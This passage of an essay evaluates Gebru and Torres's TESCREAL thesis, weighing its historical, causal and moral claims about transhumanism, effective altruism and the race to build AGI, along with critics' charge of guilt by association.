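Gebru and Torres make a historical claim about where these ideas came from, a causal claim about their effects, and a moral claim about the harm. They have considerable evidence for the historical claim in the case of transhumanism. Julian Huxley led Britain's Eugenics Society, although historians disagree about how much the present movement owes to him. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed the worry that less gifted people have more children ("dysgenic" pressures), though he thought genetic engineering would make it irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996.

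The historical connection is weaker for other parts of the acronym. Cosmism began with Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian who wanted science to raise the dead. Effective altruism draws heavily on Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. Some of its founders later worked alongside transhumanists at Oxford, but that does not show that effective altruism grew out of transhumanism.

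The thesis explains how the race to AGI began better than it explains what drives the race now. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Elon Musk was publicly recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before he helped found OpenAI. By 2026, though, AI companies had customers, shareholders and rivals, including Chinese firms with no roots in Californian mailing lists. Investors would still want a return even if every transhumanist in the industry gave up those beliefs.

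Globaia's digest of the paper adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. This makes the causal claim harder to test. An ideology can influence people who have never heard of it through the founders who hire them and the donors who pay them. In that case, though, Gebru and Torres need evidence about what those founders and donors would have done without the ideology.

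On moral grounds, Gebru and Torres argue that the old eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, that its products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of benefiting humanity helps companies escape responsibility. Their most useful argument here, which doesn't depend on history, is that nobody can say what would count as an adequate test of a system meant to do everything, whereas engineers can test a program for reading X-rays on X-rays. The July incident supports this argument, since Mythos 5 surprised its testers even in a narrow exercise. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build AI for defined tasks and give up on AGI, which would also prevent much of what Yudkowsky fears.

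Critics mostly reply that the thesis relies on guilt by association. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called it a conspiracy theory in 2023 because it lumps together philosophies that contradict each other. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also objects to treating the groups as a single movement and questions whether the label is informative.

The charge is fair wherever Gebru and Torres condemn the movement for its origins. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statisticians the idea of correlation, and they still use it. But the charge is unfair when critics of the movement object to something people do now, such as ranking embryos by predicted intelligence, because that practice needs a defence whoever thought of it first. Its defenders argue that parents choose it freely, whereas eugenicists used the law to sterilise people.

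Ozy Brennan's question has a partial answer. If you know that someone belongs to the bundle, you can guess that they take superintelligence seriously and probably hope for a posthuman future, but not what they want done about it, because Hughes, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky would each do something different. You also can't tell whether their forecasts are true. People who hope for superintelligence may well expect it too soon, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully. But Kurzweil, who had strong motives to believe in human-level AI, predicted it by 2029, and that date has held up better than those of many people who had no such hopes.
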